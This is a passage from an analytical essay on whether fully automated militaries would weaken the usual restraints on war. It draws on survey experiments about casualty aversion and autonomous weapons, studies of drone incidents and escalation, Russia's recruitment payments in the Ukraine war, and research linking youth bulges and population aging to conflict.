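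Caverley predicts that democracies, particularly unequal ones, will build armies heavy in machinery, choose weak opponents, and use expensive firepower even where infantry would work better. He sees this pattern in Vietnam, where the United States relied on artillery and aircraft against guerrillas. He also supports his argument with opinion surveys, data on military budgets, and histories of Britain and Israel.

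Other explanations fit some of the same facts. American generals had learned to rely on firepower in earlier wars, regardless of what voters wanted. The claim that governments enter small wars more easily when fewer of their soldiers are at risk is better supported than the claim about taxes. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo without losing anyone in combat, and its governments had ruled out a ground invasion largely because they feared casualties. If ground troops had been the only option, some of those governments would probably have stayed out.

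Until now, equipment has replaced soldiers much better in the air than in occupied cities. About 4,500 Americans died in Iraq, most of them after the invasion. With full automation, Caverley's argument would also apply to patrols and checkpoints. Whether the median voter would still favor such wars would depend on who paid taxes once machines produced the income, and on whether elections still mattered.

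### Russia's losses in Ukraine

If soldiers' deaths restrained leaders only through elections, they should hardly restrain an autocrat. In January 2026, CSIS estimated that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties since February 2022, including as many as 325,000 dead. By the end of 2025, the BBC and the independent Russian outlet Mediazona had confirmed almost 160,000 of the dead by name, compared with about 15,000 soldiers the Soviet Union lost in nine years in Afghanistan. No election has threatened Vladimir Putin, and he has continued the war.

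Putin's government has nonetheless worked hard to keep most families out of the war. In September 2022 he ordered the mobilization of 300,000 reservists. Hundreds of thousands of men left the country, and his approval fell from 83 to 77 percent in a month, according to the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster. He did not order another mobilization in the next three years. Russia still drafts young men for a year of service, but the government says it does not send them to fight in Ukraine. It has recruited prisoners and brought in North Korean troops, but it has relied mostly on paid volunteers.

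In the summer of 2024 Russia doubled its federal bonus for signing a military contract to 400,000 rubles, about $4,600. Moscow's city government added 1.9 million rubles, about $22,000. Together these came to more than two years of the average Russian wage. About 450,000 men signed up that year, by the official count. The payments are high partly because the country is aging and recruits are scarce, but also because the Kremlin is willing to pay to avoid calling up people who do not want to go.

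Russia also pays the families of soldiers who are killed. A March 2022 decree promised each family 5 million rubles, in addition to insurance and regional payments. The economist Vladislav Inozemtsev calculated in 2024 that if a 35-year-old fought for a year and then died, his family would receive about 14.5 million rubles in pay and compensation. In some regions that was more than he would have earned by working until 60.

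The state can afford these payments. If all 325,000 families had received the 5 million rubles, the total would be about 1.6 trillion rubles, or 12 percent of Russia's defense budget for 2025 alone. In Levada's polls, around three-quarters of Russians still say they support the armed forces, though people in an autocracy may not answer honestly.

Fear of casualties has affected who fights for Russia and how many, but it has not stopped the war. It may have greatly limited the war's scale, since a government that dared to call up another million men could have tried to take much more of Ukraine. Automation would remove that limit. A ruler with enough robot factories could enlarge the army without paying bonuses to recruits or ordering another mobilization like that of autumn 2022.

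### Aversion to killing foreign civilians

People may also oppose a war because of whom their own side kills. This objection does not depend on soldiers being at risk, so it could survive automation if it is strong enough. Johns and Davies tested it with four survey experiments in 2010, two run in both the United States and Britain and two in Britain alone, reported in *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*.

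In the first experiment, support for possible air strikes on an aggressive state's weapons facilities fell as the expected number of civilian deaths rose. The civilians' religion did not change this effect, although Americans were generally more willing to strike a Muslim country than a Christian one. Another experiment described strikes on Iran's nuclear program that would kill 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 civilians. Support dropped between 50 and 500 deaths, changed little up to 5,000, and dropped again at 50,000. People were no more tolerant of deaths when the strikes would delay the program by ten years instead of one. Calling the victims "ordinary Iranians" instead of "civilian casualties" also made no difference.

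For their third experiment, Johns and Davies made up a newspaper report about a British air strike, and some versions included a photograph of one of the dead. Respondents thought the strike was less justified when it killed 100 people instead of 10. Details about the individual victim affected how uncomfortable respondents felt, but not whether they thought the strike was right.

The last experiment compared the deaths of British soldiers with those of foreign civilians, with tolls from 5 to 5,000. At 5 or 10 deaths, respondents reacted the same way to both. As the tolls rose, support fell a little over half as fast for civilian deaths as for soldiers' deaths. That ratio is rough, because the difference between the two slopes is only borderline significant.

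These effects are modest, and respondents were given the numbers. Real news reports often omit or dispute civilian deaths. In 1991 an American air strike on the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad killed several hundred civilians. One poll found that 92 percent of Americans had heard about it, yet support for the war did not fall. The experiments measure what people would object to if they knew about civilian deaths and paid attention, which is probably more than they object to in practice.

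In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) studied the related question of whether people object to particular weapons even when the death toll is the same. In January 2023, 1,046 Americans each rated twenty possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian factory making weapons for a war against Japan. The weapon, chance of success and number of deaths varied at random.

| Feature of the strike | Share of strikes approved |
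|---|---|
| Kills "some" people | 31.5% |
| Kills "many" people | 21.4% |
| Kills "a massive amount of" people | 16.3% |
| 65% chance of success | 19.8% |
| 95% chance of success | 26.5% |

With casualties and the chance of success held equal, respondents preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. More respondents said casualties were very important to their choices than said the same of weapon type. But replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowered their ratings by 0.91 points on a five-point scale, while raising the toll from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered them by 0.57.

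The study did not include autonomous weapons, and Allison and colleagues suggest testing them next. If people came to dislike killer robots the way they dislike poison gas, automation would have created a new restraint. But the high rating of cyberattacks suggests that people are comfortable with weapons that look clean and precise, and a government would surely describe its robots that way.

### A war with no soldiers at risk

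Losing this restraint would matter most in wars against weak enemies. Suppose a government could win something worth $50 billion from a much weaker neighbor by spending $20 billion on machines. If it also expected to lose 5,000 soldiers and valued each life at $13 million, the war would cost $85 billion, more than the prize is worth. With robots instead of soldiers, the government would come out $30 billion ahead. The neighbor might see this too and give way without a fight, so some of the change would be in successful threats instead of wars. Aversion to killing foreign civilians would remain, but it is a poor substitute if it is only about half as strong and depends on news that governments can obscure.

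Automation would also remove one way the risk of soldiers' deaths helps keep the peace. During the Cold War, a small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1966 of what such troops could do: "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would have made it almost impossible for an American president to stay out of the war, and Moscow knew it. American troops in South Korea partly serve the same purpose today. A garrison of robots would be a much less convincing commitment, because a president could accept its loss without going to war. An ally with only robots on its soil would have more reason to doubt that help would come, and its enemy would have more reason to attack.

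Fear of losses would remain wherever the enemy could strike back at cities. It might grow, because an enemy with no soldiers to kill would have to hurt the public in other ways, most obviously by attacking power stations, airports and homes. A poor country that could not defeat a robot army might still smuggle explosive drones into its opponent's capital.

The surveys provide little evidence of how strongly this would restrain voters. In Allison and colleagues' study, about 87 percent of respondents expected a significant counterattack after a conventional strike, and on average they neither approved nor disapproved of such strikes. But they expected retaliation almost as often whatever the weapon, and the survey had no question about how severe it would be. The results therefore don't distinguish people who accepted danger to themselves from people who imagined an attack on a distant base.

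Britain in the 1930s is better evidence that a government can fear for its cities. British planners expected German bombing to kill as many as 600,000 people in the first two months of a war, and this fear was one reason Britain made concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938. The Blitz killed far fewer, about 43,000 civilians in eight months, and did not turn the public against the war. The fear of bombing before the war was thus much stronger than the effect of actual bombing on morale, and Germany, the aggressor, felt that fear less than Britain, which wanted peace.

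## What drones have shown so far

Soldiers' deaths can restrain a government, but they can also provoke it, because officers and voters often want to hit back when an enemy kills their troops. An army without soldiers might therefore be easier to send into danger, and its losses might be less likely to start a wider war. Drones, which are aircraft and other vehicles with nobody aboard, are the nearest thing to a test of both ideas. About 100 countries now have access to military drones (Dizikes 2025, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*), and many have used them in disputes with other states.

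### Whether drones make force easier to use

*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke 2018) starts from the bargaining model and argues that drones reduce what a state loses by fighting, which narrows the bargaining range. A drone removes the risk to its pilot, and it can circle over a target for hours until nearby civilians have left. With older weapons, a state had to choose between protecting its crews and sparing civilians, since a crew that flies lower to aim better is easier to hit. Walsh and Schulzke expected Americans to support drone strikes more readily than attacks by ground troops. Their survey experiments, run by YouGov, broadly supported this.

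Walsh later questioned this design. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) point out that leaders may choose drones for missions that would be especially dangerous for troops. People who read about a drone strike may therefore imagine a different mission from people who read about a ground attack, so their answers reflect the mission as well as the weapon. In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh led respondents to believe that the choice between drones and ground troops had depended on the weather. Support was then the same for both.

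This suggests that earlier surveys overstated how much voters care about the weapon itself. It is weaker evidence of what leaders will do, because leaders also have to consider the months after an attack. Survey respondents judge an imaginary attack before anyone has died in it, but support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as the deaths added up.

The Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes a 2016 experiment that avoids part of this problem. The Washington think tank asked 259 Americans, recruited online, about an important territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. When asked whether to send the aircraft into the disputed area, both groups read that the enemy had a 50 percent chance of shooting them down, so nobody could infer that the drone mission was riskier. Almost 52 percent approved of sending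 drones, and far fewer approved of sending crewed aircraft. If the other country sent its own aircraft, 72 percent would shoot down a drone, but only 45 percent would shoot down a crewed plane.

The pattern reversed when the respondents' own country had lost an aircraft. In that scenario, the military proposed shooting down the enemy's next plane, crewed or not. Only 23 percent approved if the enemy had shot down a drone, compared with 64 percent if it had shot down a crewed aircraft.

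As a rough calculation, suppose the probability that governments would act equaled the share of respondents who approved. A crewed flight would then lead to a shootdown and retaliation about 29 percent of the time (0.45 × 0.64), and a drone flight about 17 percent of the time (0.72 × 0.23). Retaliation would still become more common overall if governments sent more than about 1.7 times as many drones as they would have sent crewed aircraft. Real governments do not follow survey averages, but for them too, more flights could offset the lower risk of retaliation per flight.

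CNAS also questioned 656 people with an interest in security, nearly half of whom had served in the military. They gave similar answers, though whether the aircraft was a drone or crewed made less difference to their willingness to send it. Among 263 people in India, the difference between drones and crewed aircraft was small and not statistically significant, both for shooting an aircraft down and for retaliating for a lost one. Indians were also much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a lost drone. CNAS suggests that the long conflict with Pakistan over Kashmir has accustomed them to such clashes. If so, drones may do least to calm a crisis between hostile neighbors, where the danger of war is often greatest.

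### Why the loss of a drone provokes less

Officers usually work out a response to an attack together, which a survey cannot reproduce. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) therefore randomly divided 28 people with American military experience into seven teams. Each team acted as a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. The only difference was that four teams had lost a Predator drone, while three had lost a similar plane whose crew of four had all died.

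All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and none of the four drone teams did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, a random draw would have given exactly those three the crewed aircraft 1 time in 35, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But seven games are far too few to show how large the effect would be in general.

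After the attack, one drone team planned to escort future drones with fighter jets and threatened to use force next time, and another moved its flights farther from the border. But the drone players joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." In a game where the crew died, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Two of the three teams that lost crews wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, which could easily have led to more fighting.

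Anger explains only part of the difference. The drone teams worried, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, that doing nothing would invite further attacks. They also worried about killing people in retaliation. One fighter pilot warned that an airstrike carried a high risk of Katunian casualties, and an Army officer thought that bombing the wreckage could kill Katunian troops and make the crisis worse. Those objections would be much weaker if Katunia's army also consisted of machines. A government might then destroy the missile battery that had shot down its drone. Such an exchange might stay small because nobody had died, but it would be easier to start than in these games.

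Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Putting people in danger can apparently provoke retaliation even if nobody dies.

The games leave out important parts of a real crisis. They had no enemy team to hit back, and they covered only a single shootdown. The players were military planners, who think less about voters than a president does. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players who expected no retaliation were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones, so restraint after one loss can encourage another attack.

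### More conflicts, but milder ones

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, extends the argument with cases of American and Israeli drone operations. He concludes that drones lead governments to use force more often, but that these uses of force are less likely to grow into larger conflicts, a result he calls "more but milder conflicts" (quoted in Schleusener, *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*). Escalation is less likely, he argues, because the reaction to losses is calmer, drones gather intelligence that can keep a crisis under control, and a state feels less insulted by an attack from a drone.

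In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. In November, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, though it did not attack Turkey itself.

In June 2019, Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million. Donald Trump approved strikes on Iran, then called them off, saying they would have killed about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane with 31 people aboard in 1969, the United States sent a large naval force to the area but did not strike North Korea.

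None of these crewed shootdowns led to a war, so the comparisons show that drones can make a crisis milder, not that they have prevented wars. The same limit applies to Lin-Greenberg's best-known counterfactual. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. A summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev then collapsed. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone.

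Governments might also choose drones for missions where neither side wants a fight, which would make drones seem less likely to cause escalation than they are. Lin-Greenberg replies that China uses drones to watch disputed waters in the East and South China Seas, and that the United States has sent them to the Baltic region. A clash in any of these places could be very serious. These examples make it less likely that governments save drones for safe missions, but they don't rule out that governments expect less trouble when they send drones.

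Russia's flights over NATO territory in 2025 fit his pattern well. In September around twenty Russian drones entered Poland in one night, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia did not retaliate. Later that month three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace. Dizikes reports that NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, and that Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. Drones gave Russia a cheaper way to test NATO's defenses, and NATO was freer to fire on them. But neither side wanted a direct war, and Russia could deny that it had meant to send drones into Poland.

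The reaction to a drone attack also depends heavily on whether it kills anyone. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed militia used a drone to kill three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A state may feel less insulted when a drone flies over its territory or damages a building, but this case suggests that it reacts to the death of its soldiers in much the same way whether a person or a drone delivers the bomb.

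Full-scale wars fought with drones have still been deadly. Schleusener cites Azerbaijan's use of drones against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 as an example of how they widen a government's options. That war killed more than 6,000 soldiers in six weeks. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed tanks and air defenses, and expecting them to do so probably made an offensive look more attractive. In Ukraine, both armies use enormous numbers of drones, and the war is the deadliest between states in decades. Lin-Greenberg limits his claim to crises short of war and writes that his argument "does not suggest that drones prevent war."

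### Machines that choose their own targets

A person still decides what most of these drones attack. Autonomous weapons, which critics call killer robots, select and attack targets without further human input once someone has launched them. Israel's Harpy, for example, searches for an enemy radar's signal and dives into the radar. Such weapons would probably do most of the fighting in a fully automated war, so strong public dislike of them could become a new restraint on going to war.

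Polls about killer robots in general find opposition, including from about 61 percent of respondents across many countries in an Ipsos survey for Human Rights Watch. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that such questions mix views about autonomy with views about weapons, because people who dislike all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones.

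Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, separated the two by asking about six military uses of AI, some lethal and some not, with different degrees of human control. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, starting in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate each use was, from 1 to 7. They also said how strongly they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives the average answers in six of the countries.

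| | Agree that machines should never decide on life and death without human control | AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | AI defense system destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.08 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.33 | 4.15 |
| United States | 6.05 | 5.22 | 4.31 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.30 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.49 | 5.50 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.40 | 5.06 |

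The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. People who agreed strongly that machines should never decide on life and death often gave a middling score or better to a machine that does so. The wording may have raised the scores, since the question described a defensive system attacking enemy units on a battlefield. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would meet more principled opposition. Many people also had no settled view, including the 28.5 percent in France who answered "cannot assess" to all six questions.

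General optimism about AI affected these ratings much more than moral objections did. Other things equal, people one standard deviation more optimistic about AI's benefits rated the autonomous system about 0.74 points higher, while people one standard deviation more opposed on principle rated it about 0.17 points lower. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favorable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may expect rivals to build such weapons anyway, though the survey cannot confirm this.

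*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports an experiment in which information about accuracy greatly reduced the dislike of autonomous drones. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a United Nations-backed force that had received intelligence about a suspected insurgent training camp in a Nigerian village. They chose between a drone with a remote human pilot and one that would pick its own target. With no further information, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone. Telling them that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents doubled the odds of choosing it, which implies a share of about 13 percent. Telling them that the autonomous drone was modestly less likely to do so raised the odds another tenfold, which implies about 60 percent. A larger accuracy advantage had no significant further effect, so a sizable minority still wanted a human pilot.

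Many people evidently oppose autonomous weapons because they expect them to hit the wrong targets. A separate sample of 300 Americans guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone had a 55 percent risk of misidentifying its target, compared with 37 percent for the piloted one. Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not increase support.

Most research on attitudes to drone strikes has focused on the United States (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein 2025, *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*), as has much of the work on autonomous weapons. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment on autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target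 changed opinions in similar ways in all four countries, and support was highest in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which makes the Nigerian scenario somewhat more relevant to wars between states than it first appears.

Some people would object however accurate the machines became. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) found in two American surveys that moral conviction was common, although some opposition depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. People with firm convictions might sustain a campaign for a ban. Others could change their minds if a government told them that its weapons were more accurate than soldiers, and in wartime they would have few ways to check that claim.

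Public dislike of autonomous weapons has not stopped governments from pursuing them so far. Governments began discussing limits at the United Nations in 2013, but ten years later they had made no substantive progress, with some wanting to exploit the technology and others worried about its effects. In 2026 the Pentagon publicly disputed restrictions that Anthropic wanted to place on military uses of its AI models. Public dislike may still affect how governments use these weapons, for example by making them keep a person in charge of each strike when that puts them at little disadvantage. It would be a much weaker restraint where waiting for a person's approval meant losing the battle.

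### What a robot army would change

American drones have mostly attacked militants who could not shoot them down or strike back at the United States. Walsh and Schulzke emphasize that drones reduce the burden of war most in these conflicts. The drones of the 2010s flew slowly and could barely defend themselves, so a strong enemy would have destroyed many of them. People also remain in danger when drones are used against such an enemy. In Ukraine, many drone operators work close enough to the front for the other side to find and kill them.

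The losses in the wargames and in most of the incidents were also tiny. A Predator cost a little over $4 million, and one player called it mostly disposable. Lin-Greenberg accepts that a government would react more strongly if repeated losses seriously weakened its military, and that a country with a small fleet would reach that point sooner. A fully automated army would consist of drones, so a government that lost a third of them in a surprise attack would have to give way or hit back before the enemy could press its advantage, even though no soldier had died.

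Fast factories would make such a loss less serious, since a government able to replace its machines in a month could wait. But the enemy would then have a reason to attack the factories. Those attacks would bring the war to places where people live, and the calm reactions to lost drones would not reliably predict what followed.

Most of the drones in these cases were sent to observe or strike and then left, but a robot army could cross a border and stay. Ukraine and Russia already use ground robots, and in July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and robots. Robots have not yet taken and held a town by themselves. If one country's robots occupied a neighbor's province, the neighbor would lose land and perhaps its people's homes, so its leaders could not dismiss the attack on the grounds that the invading force had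 no crew.

The calm reactions also came from people who had time to talk. Lin-Greenberg's teams argued for half an hour, and Trump called off the strikes after approving them. Autonomous weapons can respond much faster, and governments might let them if they feared losing their machines in the first minutes of a war. Two automated armies on a border could then exchange fire before anyone had considered whether losing a drone justified a war.

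Some of the calming effect of drones also comes from the crewed forces behind them. A government that loses a drone can show restraint and still have a more serious response available, such as the fighter escorts that one of the wargame teams planned to send. An automated army would have no crewed aircraft to mark that difference. The next clear step after destroying the enemy's machines would be to kill civilians, and drone incidents offer little evidence about whether governments would stop before taking it.

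## Young and aging populations

Armies recruit mostly from people in their late teens and twenties, and that group is shrinking in Europe, East Asia and Latin America. Some political scientists argue that this makes war between states less likely. An older theory holds that a youth bulge, an unusually large share of young adults, makes civil war more likely. Evidence for one theory is not evidence for the other, since a country with a youth bulge may have a civil war without attacking its neighbors. Full automation could weaken the restraining effect of aging, which depends partly on governments needing young soldiers and workers. It could also make youth bulges more dangerous, since the usual explanation for the danger is that young people lack work.

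### Youth bulges and civil war

Urdal (2012), in *A Clash of Generations*, measured youth bulges as the share of people aged 15 or older who were under 25, and compared them with the outbreak of conflicts inside states from 1950 to 2000. Each extra percentage point raised the risk by more than 4 percent, after accounting for development, democracy and past conflict. In 2000 the share was about 15 percent in the typical developed country and at least 35 percent in 44 developing countries. Because these increases compound, Urdal estimated that countries with the youngest populations had about two and a half times the risk of the typical developed country.

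Two influential studies of civil war had found no such effect, but they measured young adults as a share of the whole population, including children. Suppose 20 percent of people in each of two countries are aged 15 to 24. If children make up 45 percent of the first country and 20 percent of the second, young adults are 36 percent of people aged 15 and over in the first and 25 percent in the second. The studies' measure would be the same for both countries.

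Poor countries tend to have both high birth rates and weak governments, so the correlation between large youth populations and civil conflict could still be misleading. *Youth Bulges and Civil Conflict* addresses this by estimating the size of each age group in sub-Saharan Africa from droughts in the year it was born. A 1 percent increase in the number of 15-to-19-year-olds raised the chance of low-intensity civil conflict by 2.3 percentage points, while the number of 10-to-14-year-olds made no difference. Droughts may also leave survivors poorer, which could explain some of the effect.

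The risk seems to apply to only some civil wars. Cincotta (2019), in *Article Review 126*, reports that states with young populations face more revolutions, but that age structure has little or no relationship with ethnic wars over territory.

### If nobody had a job

The economist Paul Collier suggested that large youth cohorts make rebels easier to recruit, because a young person without a job gives up little by joining. Full automation would put everyone in that position, so Collier's argument, taken alone, implies that people of every age would be potential rebels.

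The evidence that youth bulges raise the risk of conflict is stronger than the evidence that unemployment is the reason. Urdal found that youth bulges were no more dangerous during long economic declines or after rapid growth in higher education. In 55 large cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, he and Kristian Hoelscher found that large numbers of young men were generally not associated with more unrest, violent or peaceful. In support of the unemployment explanation, youth bulges raised the risk of conflict more where few men had attended secondary school, and young soldiers told interviewers that they had joined because of poverty and a lack of alternatives.

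People without jobs could still have something to lose by rebelling. If a government paid everyone $1,000 a month and could stop the payments to anyone who took up arms, a person who joined a rebellion would lose as much income as one who left a job with that wage. Once machines did the fighting, rebels would also need money, parts and software more than recruits.

The years before full automation may be more dangerous. If automation took the jobs young people usually do before machines could replace infantry, rebels and governments would both find recruits plentiful and cheap. Russia, for example, could pay its volunteers much smaller bonuses if they had no other work. Aging countries could then fill their armies with human soldiers for a while.

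Brooks, Brooks and colleagues, in *Why Old Societies are the Most Peaceful*, also expect youthful countries to face more international conflict, partly because foreign governments intervene in their civil wars. Such a conflict could begin even if young people never wanted to fight a neighbor.

### Whether older states fight each other less

The political scientist Stephen Brooks, who had argued that conquering advanced economies had become much less profitable, studied conflict between states from 1960 to 2001 with Deborah Jordan Brooks, Brian Greenhill and Mark Haas. In *The Demographic Transition Theory of War* (2018), they argue that a country with a young population can recruit more soldiers, pay them less and motivate them more easily.

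Wars between states are so rare that a standard list has just over 40 that began in those years, even with a threshold of 25 deaths. The researchers therefore counted every use of force as well as every war. They used four measures of a population's age: median age, the youth-bulge ratio, the fertility rate and life expectancy at birth. They gave each pair of states the score of the state that was less advanced in the shift to long lives and small families. They then fitted curves to the data and simulated each one a thousand times to show the uncertainty.

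The risk of conflict peaks at a median age of about 20, at roughly 4 conflicts per 1,000 annual observations. It falls sharply once median age passes 30, life expectancy passes 75, or fertility drops below two births per woman. According to the paper's summary, the risk is then about one-quarter to one-third below its peak, or about 3 conflicts per 1,000 observations. The difference is real but small in absolute terms, and it would be nearly worthless for forecasting conflict in any particular country.

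On three of the four measures, risk rises at first as a population ages and falls only later, so the very youngest countries are not the most dangerous. Very young countries are often very poor, and poor states have trouble sending an army far. On the fourth measure, the youth-bulge ratio, risk is highest in the youngest countries. Cincotta found this odd, because countries with a low median age nearly always have a high youth-bulge ratio. When he repeated the simulations, the curve varied widely at the youngest end because it included so few countries.

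Cincotta raises the possibility that the fall in conflict after a median age of 30 is an effect of democracy, because democracies seldom fight each other. Since the early 1970s, countries have most often become stable liberal democracies at a median age of about 29. Spain did so at 30 and South Korea at 26. The peace among democracies may also be partly an effect of age.

Another reason for caution is that the study counts a pair as old only if both states are old. The 1991 war between the American-led coalition and Iraq, for example, is scored by Iraq's median age, which was below 20. The result is therefore better evidence of how old states treat each other than of how they treat young ones. Before 2001, most pairs of old states were in Europe or consisted of American allies, which had other reasons not to fight.

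More recent conflicts give the theory mixed support. Four of the eight interstate conflicts of 2025 involved at least one country with a median age above 30. Both sides had a median age that high only in Russia's war with Ukraine, which was by far the deadliest. The United States and Iran, which went to war in 2026, also both have median ages above 30. Haas (2025) points out in *The Coming Pax Geriatrica* that people over 65 made up an average of only 5 percent of the population in the states that started violent conflicts from 2012 to 2023, about half the world average. But that average covers many small conflicts, so it is weak evidence about which states start the largest wars.

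An early forecast went badly wrong for a similar reason. Christian Mesquida and Neil Wiener had found that countries with more men aged 15 to 29 for every 100 men over 30 lost more soldiers in combat. In *World Peace, Thanks To Old Men?* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson noted that the world average of this ratio would fall from 77 in 1990 to 47 in 2020, and predicted that war casualties might fall by 30 to 50 percent or more per decade. Instead, conflict deaths exceeded 181,000 in 2025, six times the 2008 level, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace's website, Vision of Humanity. A few very large wars produced most of the increase, and Hanson had warned that average casualties could be hard to predict.

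### Fewer recruits and more robots

Automation would remove the most direct way aging promotes peace, which is by creating a shortage of soldiers. Haas calculates that between 2020 and 2050 the number of people aged 18 to 23 will fall by nearly 48 million (42 percent) in East Asia and by over 8 million (17 percent) in Europe. Japan filled only 93 percent of its authorized military positions on average from 2000 to 2021, and Russia consistently missed its recruitment targets in the 2010s.

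Recruits also cost more when they are scarce. Suppose a country spends $50 billion a year on defense and has 200,000 soldiers who cost $100,000 each. That leaves $30 billion for weapons, fuel and everything else. If the country has to raise pay by half to fill its ranks, it has only $20 billion left. Haas (2015), in *Population Ageing and the Future of the Great Powers*, expected this pressure to keep other great powers from catching up with the United States, which is aging more slowly. A robot army would have no wage bill, but the government would still owe pensions to its former soldiers for decades.

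Some aging countries are already looking to machines for this reason. In a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, Andreas Urbanski argues that fighting machines are becoming a "demographic necessity" for China, Russia and Germany. China's workforce will shrink by at least a quarter by 2050. Russia has had roughly 1.4 million soldiers killed or wounded in Ukraine. Germany can barely find enough volunteers to reach its NATO target of 260,000 soldiers and has passed a law preparing for a possible return to conscription.

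China has the industry to act on this. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States and 26,982 in Germany, and its companies sold almost 90 percent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025. But these figures reflect industrial capacity more than military capacity. Urbanski expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies rather than fight, and AI-powered robots still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks, according to Stanford researchers cited by Vision of Humanity.

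Ukraine, which is aging and at war, has gone further in replacing soldiers with machines. RUSI's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’* (2026) quotes the researcher Robert Tollast, who thinks a battle of robots against robots is "a matter of time." CSIS's *Fewer Soldiers, More Drones* describes drones as a welcome replacement for soldiers because Ukraine has so few young people.

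Governments buy robots only partly because of demography. Urbanski has worked in military hardware production at Airbus, and that industry benefits from the argument that governments have no choice but to buy such machines. Israel, where families average almost three children, is among the leading makers and users of military drones. A government with plenty of recruits may want robots simply because they work and keep its soldiers alive.

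Haas doubts that technology can fully solve the problem. He argues that fighting insurgents and holding enemy territory still take many soldiers, and that advanced equipment needs skilled people to operate and repair it. He cites a 2022 report by the US Congressional Research Service, which said that uncrewed aircraft are likely to require at least as many military personnel as crewed ones. *The Senior Bulge* (Cosgrove, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) also finds that drones mainly help in operations that never needed large ground forces.

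These are good reasons to expect a shortage of soldiers to restrain aging countries for some years yet. These reasons would not hold in a fully automated economy, where machines would also repair the drones, study their video and patrol the streets.

### Pensions, armies and growth

An old population also needs public money that could otherwise go to the army. Haas reports that a state becomes significantly less likely to start a militarized dispute once social welfare takes more than 25 percent of its government's budget. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, pensions, unemployment benefits and similar payments took nearly 21 percent on average in 2021. China's spending on pensions and health care rose from 4.4 percent of GDP in 2009 to 8 percent in 2020, and is forecast to reach roughly 20 percent in 2050.

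The 25 percent threshold for welfare spending may not be a cause, because many of the countries that reach it are European democracies that have relied on American protection and so had less need for large armies.

Automation would loosen this link if it made the economy grow. Suppose a country spends 20 percent of its GDP on the elderly and 2 percent on its army. If machines tripled output and benefits rose only with prices, the elderly would cost less than 7 percent of GDP, and the government could increase military spending many times over without cutting their benefits. But retirees might demand a share of the new wealth. People of working age would also need an income without wages, and supporting them could cost far more than pensions do now. Military spending would then face more competition for the budget than it does today, provided that citizens could still make the government pay.

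Haas's argument also depends partly on aging slowing economic growth. He argues that older workforces are less productive because workers do best in their forties. AI may not make up for this. During the information technology boom from 1995 to 2005, a measure of Japan's gains from innovation grew only one-quarter as much as in the previous decade, while the number of people in their forties fell by 29 percent relative to other workers. Japan was also recovering from a financial crash, but this is a plausible warning about AI that helps people work. Full automation would remove this cause of slower growth because there would be no workforce to age.

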